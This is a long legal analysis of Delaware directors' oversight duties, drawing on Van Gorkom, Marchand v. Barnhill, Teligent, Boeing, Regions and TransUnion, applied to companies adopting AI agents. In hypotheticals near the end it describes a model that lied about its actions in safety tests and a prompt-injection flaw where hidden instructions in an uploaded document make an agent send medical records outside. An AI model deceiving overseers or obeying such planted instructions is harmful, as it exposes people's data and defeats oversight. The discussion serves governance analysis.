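*Van Gorkom* alarmed American boards. *Proceduralism* (Mitchell 2023) describes it as the first of three rulings within eighteen months that weakened the business judgment rule. Delaware's legislature soon allowed companies to adopt exculpation clauses. According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court would probably not hold directors liable on the same facts today, even without such a clause. *Van Gorkom* is therefore a better guide to careful board practice than to directors' liability.

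### Whom the directors may rely on

Few directors could test an AI model themselves, and Delaware law does not expect them to. Section 141(e) of the state's corporation statute says that directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information, opinions and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They may also rely on any other person, on two conditions. The director must reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence, and somebody must have selected the person with reasonable care on the company's behalf. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware’s General Corporation Law* (2010) mentions lawyers, economists, investment bankers and professors. (The firm acted for the defendants in both *Citigroup* and *Goldman Sachs*, and argues for a generous reading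 of the section.)

The protection applies only if the report deals with the matter the board is deciding and, in Horsey's words, deserves "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk did not qualify because he had not read the agreement he was describing, and Romans's remarks did not because his study was about something else.

A vendor's assurance may not qualify under section 141(e). The section's wording doesn't exclude vendors, and a developer's engineers are certainly experts on its model. But the company probably chose the developer for its product, not its advice, so it is doubtful that anyone selected it as an adviser. The developer also profits if the board approves, and it may know very little about the customer's systems. If its sales team says that a model is reliable, but the developer promises no accuracy in its standard terms and calls the safeguards "incomplete" in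 its prospectus, a director who trusts the sales team is relying on something the developer would not put in writing.

A court would probably treat the vendor's statements as part of what the board knew, but would be reluctant to accept them as all of it. The directors would be much safer relying on a company officer who had tested the vendor's claims on the company's systems and reported what the tests did not cover. If nobody at the company can do this, an outside evaluator with no stake in the sale could.

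### Adopting frontier AI, and refusing it

Managers at a hypothetical building-supplies company want AI agents to order stock and pay suppliers, which they expect will save $40 million a year. The chief technology officer estimates a 1 in 200 chance each year of a disastrous failure costing $600 million. The average cost of the risk is then $3 million a year (600 ÷ 200), far less than the saving.

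The directors ask where the 1-in-200 estimate came from, and learn that it is partly guesswork. They ask whether the company could survive losing $600 million, what the agents can do without a person's approval, and how much the developer would pay. Then they approve the plan. If the disaster happens in the second year, the business judgment rule should protect them, even if the true chance was far higher. They knew the estimate was weak and took the risk for the company's benefit.

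Suppose the directors hear the same answers and refuse, because they do not want to risk the company on a guess. A competitor adopts the agents, cuts its prices and takes a fifth of their customers. The rule protects this decision too. A shareholder who sued over the lost savings would be asking the court to punish directors for failing to predict the future and profit from it. Chandler gave this as an absurd consequence of the Citigroup shareholders' theory. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats both deploying AI and declining to deploy it as strategic questions for the board.

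Fear of being left behind is a poor reason for a board to hurry. Trans Union's directors were held liable for their rushed decision even though Pritzker had given them a deadline of three days and the company's lawyer had told them they might be sued if they turned him down.

A board that never discusses AI is in a weaker legal position than one that considers and rejects it, because the business judgment rule protects decisions and the first board has not made one. If the company has the usual exculpation clause, though, its directors would still pay damages only for acting disloyally or in bad faith.

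The facts that would remove protection are much the same whether the board adopts or refuses:

| What went wrong | When the board adopts | When the board refuses | Would directors pay, despite an exculpation clause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal interest | Most directors hold large stakes in the developer | Most directors own the staffing agency that the agents would replace | Possibly, if the decision was unfair to the company |
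| Too little information | They approve after a sales demonstration, with no paper on what could fail | They reject the proposal unread | No, if they were only careless |
| Bad faith | They know that the agents will break the law | They know that refusing will harm the company, and do it to help a friend | Yes |
| Waste | They pay a price that no sensible businessperson would pay | Hardly arises | Probably; Chandler doubted that the clause covers waste |

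When a board adopts the AI, the rule protects only the decision to adopt it. The rule does not cover whether the directors then monitored the agents, an issue the Blue Bell case addresses.

### Whether opacity weakens the case for deference

Montagnani and Passador, law professors at Bocconi University, argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* (2026) that AI undermines the reasons for courts to defer to directors. In their view, courts defer because directors' decisions, even the bad ones, are really their own. Companies increasingly use AI to decide whom to employ, whom to lend to and which risks to take. If the directors neither understand the system nor question it, the judgment is no longer theirs, and a court that deferred to them would be protecting "not discretion, but abdication".

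The article proposes to keep the rule but limit its reach. Courts would still defer to directors where AI informs human judgment, but not where AI replaces it. Directors would not have to read code, but they would need to know enough to ask the right questions. They would also need records to prove that they had asked, including records of any disagreement with the system's recommendations. In the article's example, a company's system gradually moves staff out of rural areas. Profits rise and the board is pleased, but when a parliamentary inquiry asks who chose the system's priorities, no director can say.

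Montagnani and Passador also compare AI vendors to the financial advisers in several Delaware takeover cases, where judges faulted boards for trusting advisers who had conflicts of interest. The comparison is useful but limited. A seller's interest in the sale is obvious, so a director can allow for it more easily than for an interest that a hired adviser has not disclosed.

The best reply is that courts also defer because judges are bad at assessing business decisions. Chandler relied on this reason when he discussed hindsight, and Glasscock called judges "ill-suited by training" to second-guess directors. Opacity makes the problem worse. If the directors cannot tell why a model acted as it did, a judge looking back three years later is unlikely to do better, and will also know that the decision ended badly. Directors have always relied on things they could not see into, from complex securities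 to the minds of their own employees, and choosing to do so is still a human decision.

The reply seems right about the decision to adopt. The directors of the building-supplies company did not understand the model's inner workings, but they knew this and weighed it against $40 million a year. Montagnani and Passador have a stronger argument where the board substitutes a model's reasoning for its own, for instance by buying a competitor on a model's recommendation that nobody present can explain. But *Van Gorkom* already covers that case, because the board has accepted a number without asking where it came from. A court would not need a new theory of AI to find such a board uninformed.

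In *Citigroup*, Chandler noted that the risk committee existed and met, and faulted the shareholders for not explaining what was wrong with it. He did not assess the quality of its twelve meetings in 2007. The article therefore goes too far in citing the case as a sign that courts now examine the quality of a board's process.

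## Blue Bell: reporting systems for the central risk

Jack Marchand, a shareholder in the Texas ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries, alleged that its board had no reporting system, which Citigroup's shareholders could not say of their board. The Delaware Supreme Court let his suit proceed. The case is the main authority on when directors must have their own way to learn about a risk rather than leave it to management.

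### The outbreak and the board's minutes

Blue Bell was one of the largest ice-cream makers in the United States and made little else, so contaminated ice cream was the most obvious thing that could ruin it. Inspectors found faults in its plants from 2009. Tests for listeria, a bacterium that can cause fatal infections, came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, according to StudyBuddy Pro's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a summary for law students. In February 2015 the company recalled some of its products. The board met two days later and, by Marchand's account, discussed listeria for the first time.

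Three people died and at least ten fell ill, as Spivey, Phillips and Pryor (2019) recount in *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout*. Blue Bell recalled everything it sold, stopped production and laid off staff. When it then ran short of cash, the investor Moo Partners provided a $125 million credit facility and paid $100 million for the right to acquire an estimated 42% of the company, which left the existing shareholders with a much smaller stake.

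After inspecting the company's records, Marchand brought a derivative suit against two executives and the directors. According to VanHofwegen's case brief, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, management had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but the board's minutes for that year never mentioned them. Marchand also said, according to the law firm Troutman, that no board committee was responsible for food safety, no rule required managers to keep the board informed about it, and the directors had no schedule for discussing it. Managers told the directors only favourable things about food safety.

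### What the Supreme Court decided

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, written procedures for handling customer complaints and an independent safety auditor. A vice-president ran the plants and, with the chief executive, reported regularly to the board. The judge concluded that Marchand was really challenging how well the controls had worked, a claim that had failed in *Stone v. Ritter*.

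In June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Chief Justice Leo Strine's opinion distinguishes management's controls from the board's. Blue Bell's directors argued that managers had discussed operations with them. Strine replied that managers touch on some operational issue at every board meeting of every company, so if that were enough, the oversight duty would be "a chimera". Directors can design a system to suit their company, but they must "make a good faith effort" to have one that reports to the board on the company's central compliance risks.

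It also did not help the directors that Blue Bell had met some of the food regulators' requirements. An inspector checks a plant against the rules and tells its managers what is wrong. The directors don't learn of the findings unless somebody has arranged for them to reach the board. AmSouth, the bank in *Stone*, had such an arrangement.

The Supreme Court did not find any Blue Bell director liable. It ruled at the pleading stage, before anyone had tested Marchand's allegations. If the directors had in fact talked about food safety every month but kept poor minutes, Marchand's complaint could still have survived the motion to dismiss.

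### A settlement in a different suit, and a trial

Blue Bell's $60 million settlement in 2020 ended a suit by investors in a related limited partnership, not Marchand's case. The investors relied on duties in their partnership agreement, which set a different standard from the oversight duty, as the Delaware law firm Morris James explains. The settlement consisted of $15 million in cash and the cancellation of a $45.2 million loan, according to The Texas Lawbook, a legal news service. Blue Bell later argued that the settlement had also released Marchand's claims, but a judge rejected the argument in December 2025.

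By then a committee of Blue Bell's board had investigated the outbreak, taken over the claims on the company's behalf and handed them back to the estate of Marchand, who had died in 2022. The trial opened on 24 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports the testimony of Paul Kruse, the former chief executive, who had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour over the outbreak. He said that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported testimony from the vice-president of operations that Blue Bell found possible listeria in its ice cream in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further tests and sold the products. The issue for the directors is whether they had set up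 a way to be told about such things.

After the trial, Bloomberg Law predicted that the directors would very probably win, though testimony about their reporting system had drawn some skepticism from the court. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, so more than seven years after the Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand*, nobody knows whether the facts alleged there would amount to bad faith after a trial. The decision's practical effect has been on settlements. In a later suit, the court refused to dismiss claims that directors of the drug distributor Cencora had knowingly ignored suspiciously large opioid shipments, and the case settled for $111 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026).

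### Teligent: a drug company with no system

The clearest recent example of a missing reporting system is *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025), decided by Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery. Teligent made generic skin creams and injectable drugs, and needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make them. The complaint alleged that no board committee oversaw compliance with the FDA's rules. The audit committee met thirty times between 2017 and 2021, and the subject never appears in its minutes.

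In September 2016 the FDA inspected Teligent's main laboratory without notice and listed five problems. The chief executive, Jason Grenfell-Gardner, suggested mentioning the inspection in the slides for a board meeting that month. The chief scientific officer, Stephen Richardson, answered, "my view is no", and neither the slides nor the minutes refer to it. The minutes first show the board discussing the FDA's findings in November 2017, when Grenfell-Gardner said he expected no harm to future approvals. In 2019 the FDA formally warned Teligent that its products were "adulterated". Before an inspection that year, a manager had written to Grenfell-Gardner about one part of a plant: "We don't have enough lipstick for that pig." In August 2021 inspectors listed fifteen possible violations, and six weeks later Teligent filed for bankruptcy.

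McCormick called these allegations "about as close to an utter failure as it gets" and let the claim that the board had no reporting system proceed. The directors argued that they must have had oversight because they knew about some of the FDA's letters. She answered that managers had told them only when the managers chose to, which *Marchand* had already held was not enough.

But she dismissed the claim that the directors had ignored red flags. Managers had decided what the board heard and how serious it sounded, so she could not infer that the directors had recognised a warning and disregarded it. When a board hears less, it is harder to show that it ignored red flags but easier to show that it failed to set up a reporting system. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that even detailed reports of serious risks do not by themselves prove bad faith. Grenfell-Gardner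 and Richardson, who knew about the letters, must still face a claim that they failed to pass on the warnings.

McCormick also wrote that a court must look for some signs that a system is effective, not just that it exists. This goes a little further than *Stone*, where a system that failed still protected the directors. The difference matters to any adopter that expects a committee with "AI" in its title to be enough. Teligent had a committee that met regularly but dealt with other matters.

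An ordinary shareholder might not have got as far. Teligent's bankruptcy administrator controlled the company, so he did not have to show that demand was futile, and he could read the managers' emails before writing his complaint. No court has found anyone liable in this case either. In August, McCormick (2026) refused to let the defendants seek judgment without a trial, except on whether some of the claims were filed too late.

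### Which risks are central when a company adopts AI

Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* observes that Delaware's judges have not given a clear test for when a risk is mission-critical, which would require the board itself to have a way to monitor it. The wording of the rule is also not fully settled. McCormick pointed out in a footnote that the rule in *Marchand* refers to "central compliance risks", and that some of these may not be mission-critical. Under either wording, the established cases mostly concern a law that the company must obey to stay in business.

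One way to find the central risk is to ask what the company would still have to do if it switched the AI off. If a recruitment agency stopped using AI to draft emails, its staff would write them and the agency would carry on. Neither the AI nor any legal duty it serves is central, so the board can leave the tool to management. But if a law firm gave the same tool access to its clients' files, its duty of confidentiality would be central, as it was before the firm bought the tool.

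A bank that screens payments for money laundering would have to do so with or without AI. The legal duty is central, and the AI is a means of performing it. The board should already receive reports on money laundering, as AmSouth's did. Once a model does the screening, those reports are of little use unless they also cover the model, for instance by including the results of human rechecks on a sample of the payments it cleared.

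A hospital that uses AI for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, would also have to keep sorting them, because federal law requires most American hospitals with an emergency department to examine anyone who comes there for treatment. Patient safety is as central to a hospital as food safety was to Blue Bell, though here a mistake by the AI can reach a patient within minutes. Suppose a hospital chain sees 400,000 emergency patients a year, and its model wrongly ranks one in 2,000 of them, or 200 people, as able to wait. If the directors hear only that average waiting times have fallen, they are getting the kind of favourable news that Blue Bell's managers allegedly gave their board.

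The software company is the hard case. Its agents write and release code, and it has let most of its programmers go. It could hardly release anything without the agents, so the AI itself is central. Yet no general law governs how a company must write or release software, and Chandler, in *Citigroup*, doubted that courts should police how boards monitor business risk. *Marchand* is easier to apply if a release could expose customers' personal data, because privacy law imposes a legal duty, but a shareholder would have to stretch the case to cover a bad release that would only lose customers. The Harvard essay suggests that a risk might be mission-critical without any binding law behind it, if the company relies heavily enough on what is at risk and industry guidance calls for action. It bases this on a ruling about the software company SolarWinds, in which the directors won.

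The developer's warning of catastrophe does not decide any of these examples, because the duty to have a reporting system does not depend on a warning. The system exists to bring warnings to the board. The hospital's board would need reports on triage even if Anthropic had never mentioned existential risk. The developer's warnings do affect how the system should be built. A developer that says its models may hide what they are doing gives customers good reason not to rely on a model's own account of its work.

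### Matera: the same standard, different evidence

Pierluigi Matera, a visiting professor at Boston University School of Law, develops this point in a 2026 paper, *From Red Flags to Black Boxes*, and summarises the paper in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He argues that AI does not change the legal standard. Shareholders must still show bad faith, and directors do not have to understand how a model works or guarantee that it will work. But a board that relies on AI has to show its good faith with different evidence, such as records that somebody tested the system, reviewed it periodically and had a way to report problems.

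Matera's most original argument concerns companies that use AI for monitoring. Many now use it to look for fraud, watch their networks and sift employees' complaints, so which warnings people see depends partly on a model. If the model misses a problem, the directors may never see a red flag, and Matera accepts that they are then not liable for ignoring one, because otherwise the oversight duty would become a duty to avoid mistakes.

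In *Algorithmic Oversight*, however, Matera adds that directors may receive signs that the monitoring has broken down, which he calls "second-order red flags". Suppose a bank's compliance staff used to send a board committee forty serious cases a quarter, and the number falls to six after a model takes over. Criminals may have gone elsewhere, or the model may be missing them. If a regulator then asks about accounts that the model had cleared, the directors have a reason to find out which explanation is right. Doing nothing at that point could support a finding of bad faith, even though nobody had shown them a laundered payment.

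*Giuliano* supports much of this. Teligent's managers filtered what the board heard, so the red-flags claim against the directors failed. If a model filtered out the same news, that would probably protect the directors from a red-flags claim too, but it would not protect them from a claim that they had no proper system if they had let the model decide what to report and never arranged for anyone to check it. Matera is less convincing when he cites *Stone* as a case about failing to respond to repeated violations, because the shareholders in *Stone* conceded that no red flags had reached the board, and they lost.

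If courts come to expect all these records, the standard may not really stay the same, because a board with no validation reports would be worse off than a similar board was before AI. Matera answers that a court would ask only whether the directors made a genuine effort, and would not evaluate the algorithm. That is right as a statement of the law. In practice, though, a judge who follows McCormick in looking for signs of effectiveness will have to read the test results, and may find it hard not to form a view of them.

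Matera expects the new evidence to help shareholders in some cases and directors in others. An AI system may log every alert it suppressed, a far fuller record than the emails between Teligent's managers. Much depends on who can get access to that record. A bankruptcy administrator would have all of it, but an ordinary shareholder has to ask the company for its records before suing, and Delaware's legislature has recently narrowed what the company must hand over.

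## Boeing: when a warning requires the board to act

Once a board has a working reporting system, it will hear more bad news than it can act on. The directors may leave most of it to management, but a few warnings require them to act themselves. Shareholders of the aircraft maker Boeing have twice sued its directors over safety. The same judge, Morgan Zurn, let the first suit go ahead in 2021 and dismissed the second in August 2026.

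### The 737 MAX crashes

In August 2011 Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an updated airliner with larger engines, to compete with a new Airbus. According to three people at the meeting, no director asked how the engines would affect safety. The engines turned out to push the aircraft's nose up in flight, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push it back down. The software relied on a single external sensor that birds, lightning or freezing weather could disrupt.

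On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. The software had forced the aircraft down in both crashes.

Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, had to take the shareholders' account as true. By that account, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but never mentioned the safety of the 737 MAX before regulators grounded the plane. Employees could complain to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. In summer 2018 an engineer at the 737 factory wrote that he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane", but nobody told the directors.

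After the Lion Air crash, the American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), estimated that the fleet would average one fatal crash from MCAS every two to three years unless Boeing changed the software. Boeing's own analysis produced the same estimate. But the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, did not mention MCAS when he first wrote to the directors, a week after the crash. His half-page message told them the fleet was safe. On 12 November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the system. Muilenburg assured the directors that the article was "categorically false".

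Zurn found two claims adequate. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) summarises them as alleging that the board had no means of overseeing safety before the Lion Air crash, and that it ignored red flags between that crash and the next.

The parties settled two months later for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers agreed to pay Boeing the money, less fees and expenses, and no director had to pay anything, according to OPB's *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021). Boeing also promised a board committee on aerospace safety, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and an ombudsman for employees' safety concerns.

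### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. Boeing's workers had removed the plug's four bolts to repair faulty rivets in the fuselage, which was made by a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, and had not put the bolts back. None of the workers had experience with door plugs. Nobody recorded the bolts' removal or inspected the work afterwards.

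The FAA then audited Boeing and alleged 97 failures to comply with its requirements. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that had let it avoid prosecution over the crashes.

Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued, arguing that the directors had ignored what they were told. The funds could hardly claim that Boeing still had no reporting system. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, noted that the board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting and that its safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, though several of those meetings took place after the blowout. The funds had obtained the board's papers before suing, and 95 pages of their complaint listed reports that they called red flags. The reports covered seven topics, and Zurn did not accept that any of them required the board to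 step in.

| What the directors heard about | Why it was not a red flag |
|---|---|
| A new and inexperienced workforce after the pandemic | This was a business risk |
| Defective parts from suppliers, especially Spirit | This was a business risk, and management was reporting on the repairs |
| Repairs to earlier mistakes, and work done out of sequence | This was a business risk, and normal in complex manufacturing |
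| Debris left inside aircraft, above Boeing's own limit | Nothing in the complaint linked it to the blowout |
| Missing tools and unapproved parts | Nothing in the complaint linked them to the blowout |
| Retaliation against employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf | Nothing in the complaint linked it to the blowout |
| Bad records: steps wrongly stamped as complete, and parts removed without a note | Management was working on the stamping, and the directors did not know that any FAA letters concerned removals |

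Zurn wrote that Delaware law does not hold directors liable "merely because a general risk materialized", and that the board had seen "yellow flags" at most. She agreed with Boeing's lawyers that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". She also worried that if the funds won, a board that demanded frequent and frank reports would be creating evidence against itself, while a board that asked for little would look innocent.

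The funds also accused the directors of setting production targets that they knew Boeing could not meet safely. The complaint itself undermined this accusation, because it showed that Boeing had postponed its targets, moving a goal of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. A company that sets a date for handing work over to AI agents, and postpones it when tests go badly, would have similar evidence in its favour.

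Parts of the ruling are open to question. The blowout began with a supplier's bad rivets, inexperienced workers then made mistakes, and the board had heard about both problems. Zurn classed them as business risks, although a factory that builds aircraft badly is likely to also break the FAA's rules. The stamping reports are even harder to dismiss. In 2023 management told the directors that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn thought it was enough that management had found causes and was training people.

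Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the decision as a return to an older, stricter view of these claims. But they also point out that the facts were favourable, since Boeing's board had spent years rebuilding its safety oversight and nobody died. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, stress the value of clear committee duties and records of follow-up. They represented Boeing and its directors, but the opinion supports them on this point.

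### The test for a red flag

Zurn drew on some twenty years of Delaware decisions, and her opinion yields a test with four parts:

- What the warning signals: the company is breaking the law or is "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", and the need to act is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty.
- Who knows: the warning must have reached the directors themselves, and they must have known what it was about.
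- What counts as ignoring it: the directors must have chosen not to act. A poor response is still a response.
- How closely it relates to the harm: the misconduct that the warning points to must resemble whatever later caused the loss, and the board's inaction must have helped to cause it.

The kind of warning that requires a board to act is less settled than the list suggests. The words "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma" seem to cover a disaster in which nobody breaks the law. But Will (2024), in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, wrote that only breaches of the law count, and then only if they are "so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith". Zurn quoted both versions without choosing between them. She also quoted a court's 2022 statement that no Delaware court had yet held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk.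 If the AI a company adopts causes a disaster without any breach of the law, the choice between the two versions could decide the case against its directors.

It is also unclear what counts as ignoring a warning, because boards seldom do nothing at all. Two cases about companies in trouble with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) came out differently on this point.

### Regions: a deliberate delay

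Regions Bank charged customers overdraft fees on purchases they had enough money to cover when the bank approved them. Suppose a customer with $100 in her account bought shoes for $60, and the bank approved the payment. If a $70 electricity bill was posted before the shoe payment, she had only $30 left to cover the shoes, and the bank charged her a fee. The CFPB found this practice illegal, and in 2022 Regions agreed to pay $191 million without admitting wrongdoing.

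A shareholder sued the directors, and in *Brewer v. Turner*, McCormick (2025) assessed the warnings they had allegedly ignored. Regulators had criticised such fees in a public webinar in 2016. Bank of America had paid $410 million over its overdraft practices, and JPMorgan Chase $110 million. McCormick counted none of this as a red flag, because the complaint did not show that the board had learned of it. Two senators had written to Regions, but one letter only asked for information, and the others, sent to fifteen banks, asked them to stop charging overdraft fees during the pandemic. The directors had discussed a penalty against another bank, USAA, but USAA had broken different rules. They had also discussed a Federal Reserve bulletin that did deal with the practice, but McCormick thought even that would be hard to call a red flag by itself.

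In November 2019, however, the board's audit committee received a draft lawsuit from Jeffrey Lee, until recently the bank's deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that the fees were illegal and explained why. He said he had told management, and that executives were keeping the fees until they found other income to replace them. McCormick treated the draft as a red flag. She allowed the claim to proceed against the directors who were on the board when the draft arrived, and dismissed it against four who had already left and so never saw the warning.

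The directors had responded to Lee by hiring a law firm to investigate, and a plan to change how the bank posted payments was already under way. But the bank kept charging the fees for another twenty months. The directors argued that this was mere delay, which could never be bad faith. McCormick answered that people often delay on purpose, and the CFPB had found that Regions did so to protect its revenue. Hiring a lawyer did not excuse the directors either, particularly because the bank had blacked out most of what the lawyer told them.

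*Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, by Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, notes that Delaware's courts have often refused to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, because an accusation does not prove wrongdoing. Lee's complaint was unusually detailed, and his job had been to identify legal risks. But he had been dismissed and had a separate grievance about losing a promotion, and McCormick accepted that the directors' attacks on his credibility might succeed later. The case is still at an early stage. The directors asked to appeal immediately, but the Delaware Supreme Court refused in *Turner v. Brewer* (2025).

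### TransUnion: an honest dispute

TransUnion sells credit scores and reports to consumers. (*Van Gorkom* concerned a railway-car company called Trans Union.) The CFPB found that TransUnion had misled customers about how useful its scores were and had enrolled people in paid subscriptions after cheap trials. In a January 2017 settlement, TransUnion agreed to pay $16.9 million in redress and penalties, change its advertising and submit a compliance plan.

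The company paid promptly and removed the trial offers from its own website. But its outside lawyer, who had once worked in the CFPB's enforcement division, advised that it need not carry out the compliance plan until the CFPB confirmed that it had no objection. The CFPB never did, and in May 2019 it told the company that it had been bound all along and was probably in breach. One heading on the company's website was in 19.63-point type instead of 24-point. A notice said that lenders "may not" use the same score, when the agreed wording was that they were "not likely" to. An offer on another company's website had no box for customers to tick. The CFPB made further demands and sued in 2022.

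Will dismissed the shareholders' claim, writing that "imperfect compliance is not bad faith." Management had kept the directors informed at every stage, and each time the CFPB complained, the company had either changed something or explained why it disagreed. The directors could rely in good faith on their lawyer's advice, even though a federal judge later rejected it.

Will also wrote that an "inadequate, delayed, or misguided response" to red flags cannot amount to disloyalty. Read literally, that would have protected the Regions directors. They argued that McCormick's ruling conflicted with earlier decisions, but she disagreed. The boards' reasons for waiting can reconcile the two cases. TransUnion's directors waited after a lawyer told them that doing so was lawful. If the complaint is right, the Regions directors waited because stopping would cost money, even though a lawyer had told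 them that the practice was illegal.

### Whether a developer's warning is a red flag

Suppose a health insurer uses AI agents to settle claims and lets them read the medical records of two million members. Federal law requires the insurer to keep those records secure. An agent sends 300,000 records to a stranger. The insurer pays $150 million in penalties and compensation, and a shareholder sues the directors for ignoring a warning. Whether the lawsuit survives depends largely on which warning it was.

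#### A statement that AI could end humanity

The developer has written in its prospectus that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. The shareholder can argue that nobody knows the product better than the developer, and that a company does not say such a thing lightly about what it sells. Extinction is also the greatest possible harm, and Yim and colleagues advise directors to involve themselves more as the possible harm grows.

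A court would almost certainly not call the developer's statement a red flag. The statement does not suggest that the insurer is breaking any law, identifies nothing for the directors to fix, and describes a different disaster from the one that happened. It resembles the public warnings in *Citigroup*, or the settlements by other banks that McCormick set aside, except that the directors are more likely to have read it. If the catastrophe it described did occur, the shareholder would still have to show that the insurer's failure to act helped cause it.

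That result is sound for a leak of medical records, but the test is weaker for rare disasters, because a warning of one usually stays general until somebody discovers how it would happen. The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX identified the mechanism and the rate, which is as specific as any board could expect, but the FAA made it only after 189 people had died. Directors who wait for a warning that specific may avoid liability and still act too late to prevent deaths.

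#### A system card that reports deception

A system card is a developer's report on a new model and the results of its safety tests. Suppose the card for the insurer's model reports that in some tests the model lied about what it had done. That bears much more directly on the insurer's business than a general warning about humanity. The shareholder's case would be strongest if the insurer's staff supervised the agents mainly by reading the agents' own summaries of their work, and the directors knew it. The directors would then have known that their main safeguard depended on the honesty of a model that had lied in tests.

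The directors would answer that testers design such scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, and that a tendency seen in a laboratory does not show that anything is wrong at the insurer. Zurn accepted a similar argument, that Boeing's inexperienced workforce made mistakes more likely but was not a sign that anyone was breaking the law. The directors might also say that they never saw the system card, since such cards are long and technical and a board would normally leave them to the staff who run the agents.

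The card is probably comparable to the Federal Reserve's bulletin in *Regions*. That bulletin described the very practice that later cost the bank $191 million, yet McCormick hesitated to call it a red flag on its own, without Lee's complaint. The card alone is therefore a yellow flag. A sensible board would ask whether anyone independently checks the agents' work, but failing to ask would look more like carelessness than bad faith.

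#### A security notice about the version in use

Now suppose the developer writes to its customers that their version of the agent has a flaw. Anyone who hides instructions in an uploaded document can make the agent send files to an outside address. The developer advises customers to install a corrected version within fourteen days.

Aviation has an equivalent. Nine days after the Lion Air crash the FAA issued an emergency directive about the 737 MAX, stating that "an unsafe condition exists that requires immediate action by an owner/operator". It was addressing the airlines, which had bought the aircraft and had not designed it. The developer's notice likewise names the product, the fault and the remedy. The files at risk are ones that the insurer has a legal duty to protect, and the leak that follows is the one the notice described. (A developer is not a regulator, of course, and its deadline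 does not bind anyone by law.)

The directors' best reply is that a large company receives security notices all the time and sends them to its technical staff. They could also argue that a flaw is not yet a breach. If the notice never reached the board, the shareholder would have to argue instead, as in the Blue Bell case, that the board had no system for hearing about such notices. The same may be true if the directors saw only a line in a quarterly report saying that the developer had issued six notices. Boeing's directors knew that the FAA had sent the company letters, but the complaint did not show that they knew the letters concerned missing records of removed parts. An awkward effect of this part of the test is that a vague report protects directors better than a clear one.

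If the directors did read the notice and understood that it applied to their members' records, a court could well find it a red flag. The case would then depend on how they responded. Suppose they told management to install the correction, but the work took five weeks instead of two, and the technicians missed one server, from which the records leaked. That is imperfect compliance, as in *TransUnion*. But suppose they learned that the correction would halt claims payments for a week, and postponed it until after the year-end results. They would have left the records exposed in order to protect revenue, as the directors of Regions allegedly left customers paying illegal fees. Asking a law firm to look into the matter in the meantime would not protect them.

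#### An incident inside the insurer's own network

Three months before the large leak, an agent sends forty members' records to an outside address, and management tells the board. The directors now have evidence of a failure in their own company, not only a developer's warning, and the insurer may already have broken the law. If the agent later sends out 300,000 records, the first leak will have been a warning to the board, much as the Lion Air crash was to Boeing's board before the Ethiopian crash.

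The directors still have two good arguments. One is that they responded. After the 2018 accident, a week passed before Boeing's chief executive wrote to the directors, and they then relied on his assurances. After the 2024 blowout, the safety committee met within a day and twice more the following week, and some of its members planned to join an inspection of the factory. Directors who ask what the agent did, whether other agents could do it and who will check the repair are responding as Boeing's board did in 2024, and a court should protect them even if the repair fails.

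The other argument is that the two leaks had different causes. Perhaps the forty records leaked because an employee had given the agent the wrong address, and the 300,000 because an outsider had taken control of it. Both are failures to protect medical records, just as the crashes and the blowout were both failures of aircraft safety. But the crashes resulted from the software's design and the blowout from a fault on the factory floor, and Debevoise points out that a company's history of safety problems does not lower the standard for bad faith when the underlying risks differ. The shareholder would reply that the agents' unrestricted access to the records, which the board left in place, caused both leaks. A judge could accept either description, and the outcome might depend on how broadly she defined the problem that the leak of forty records had revealed.

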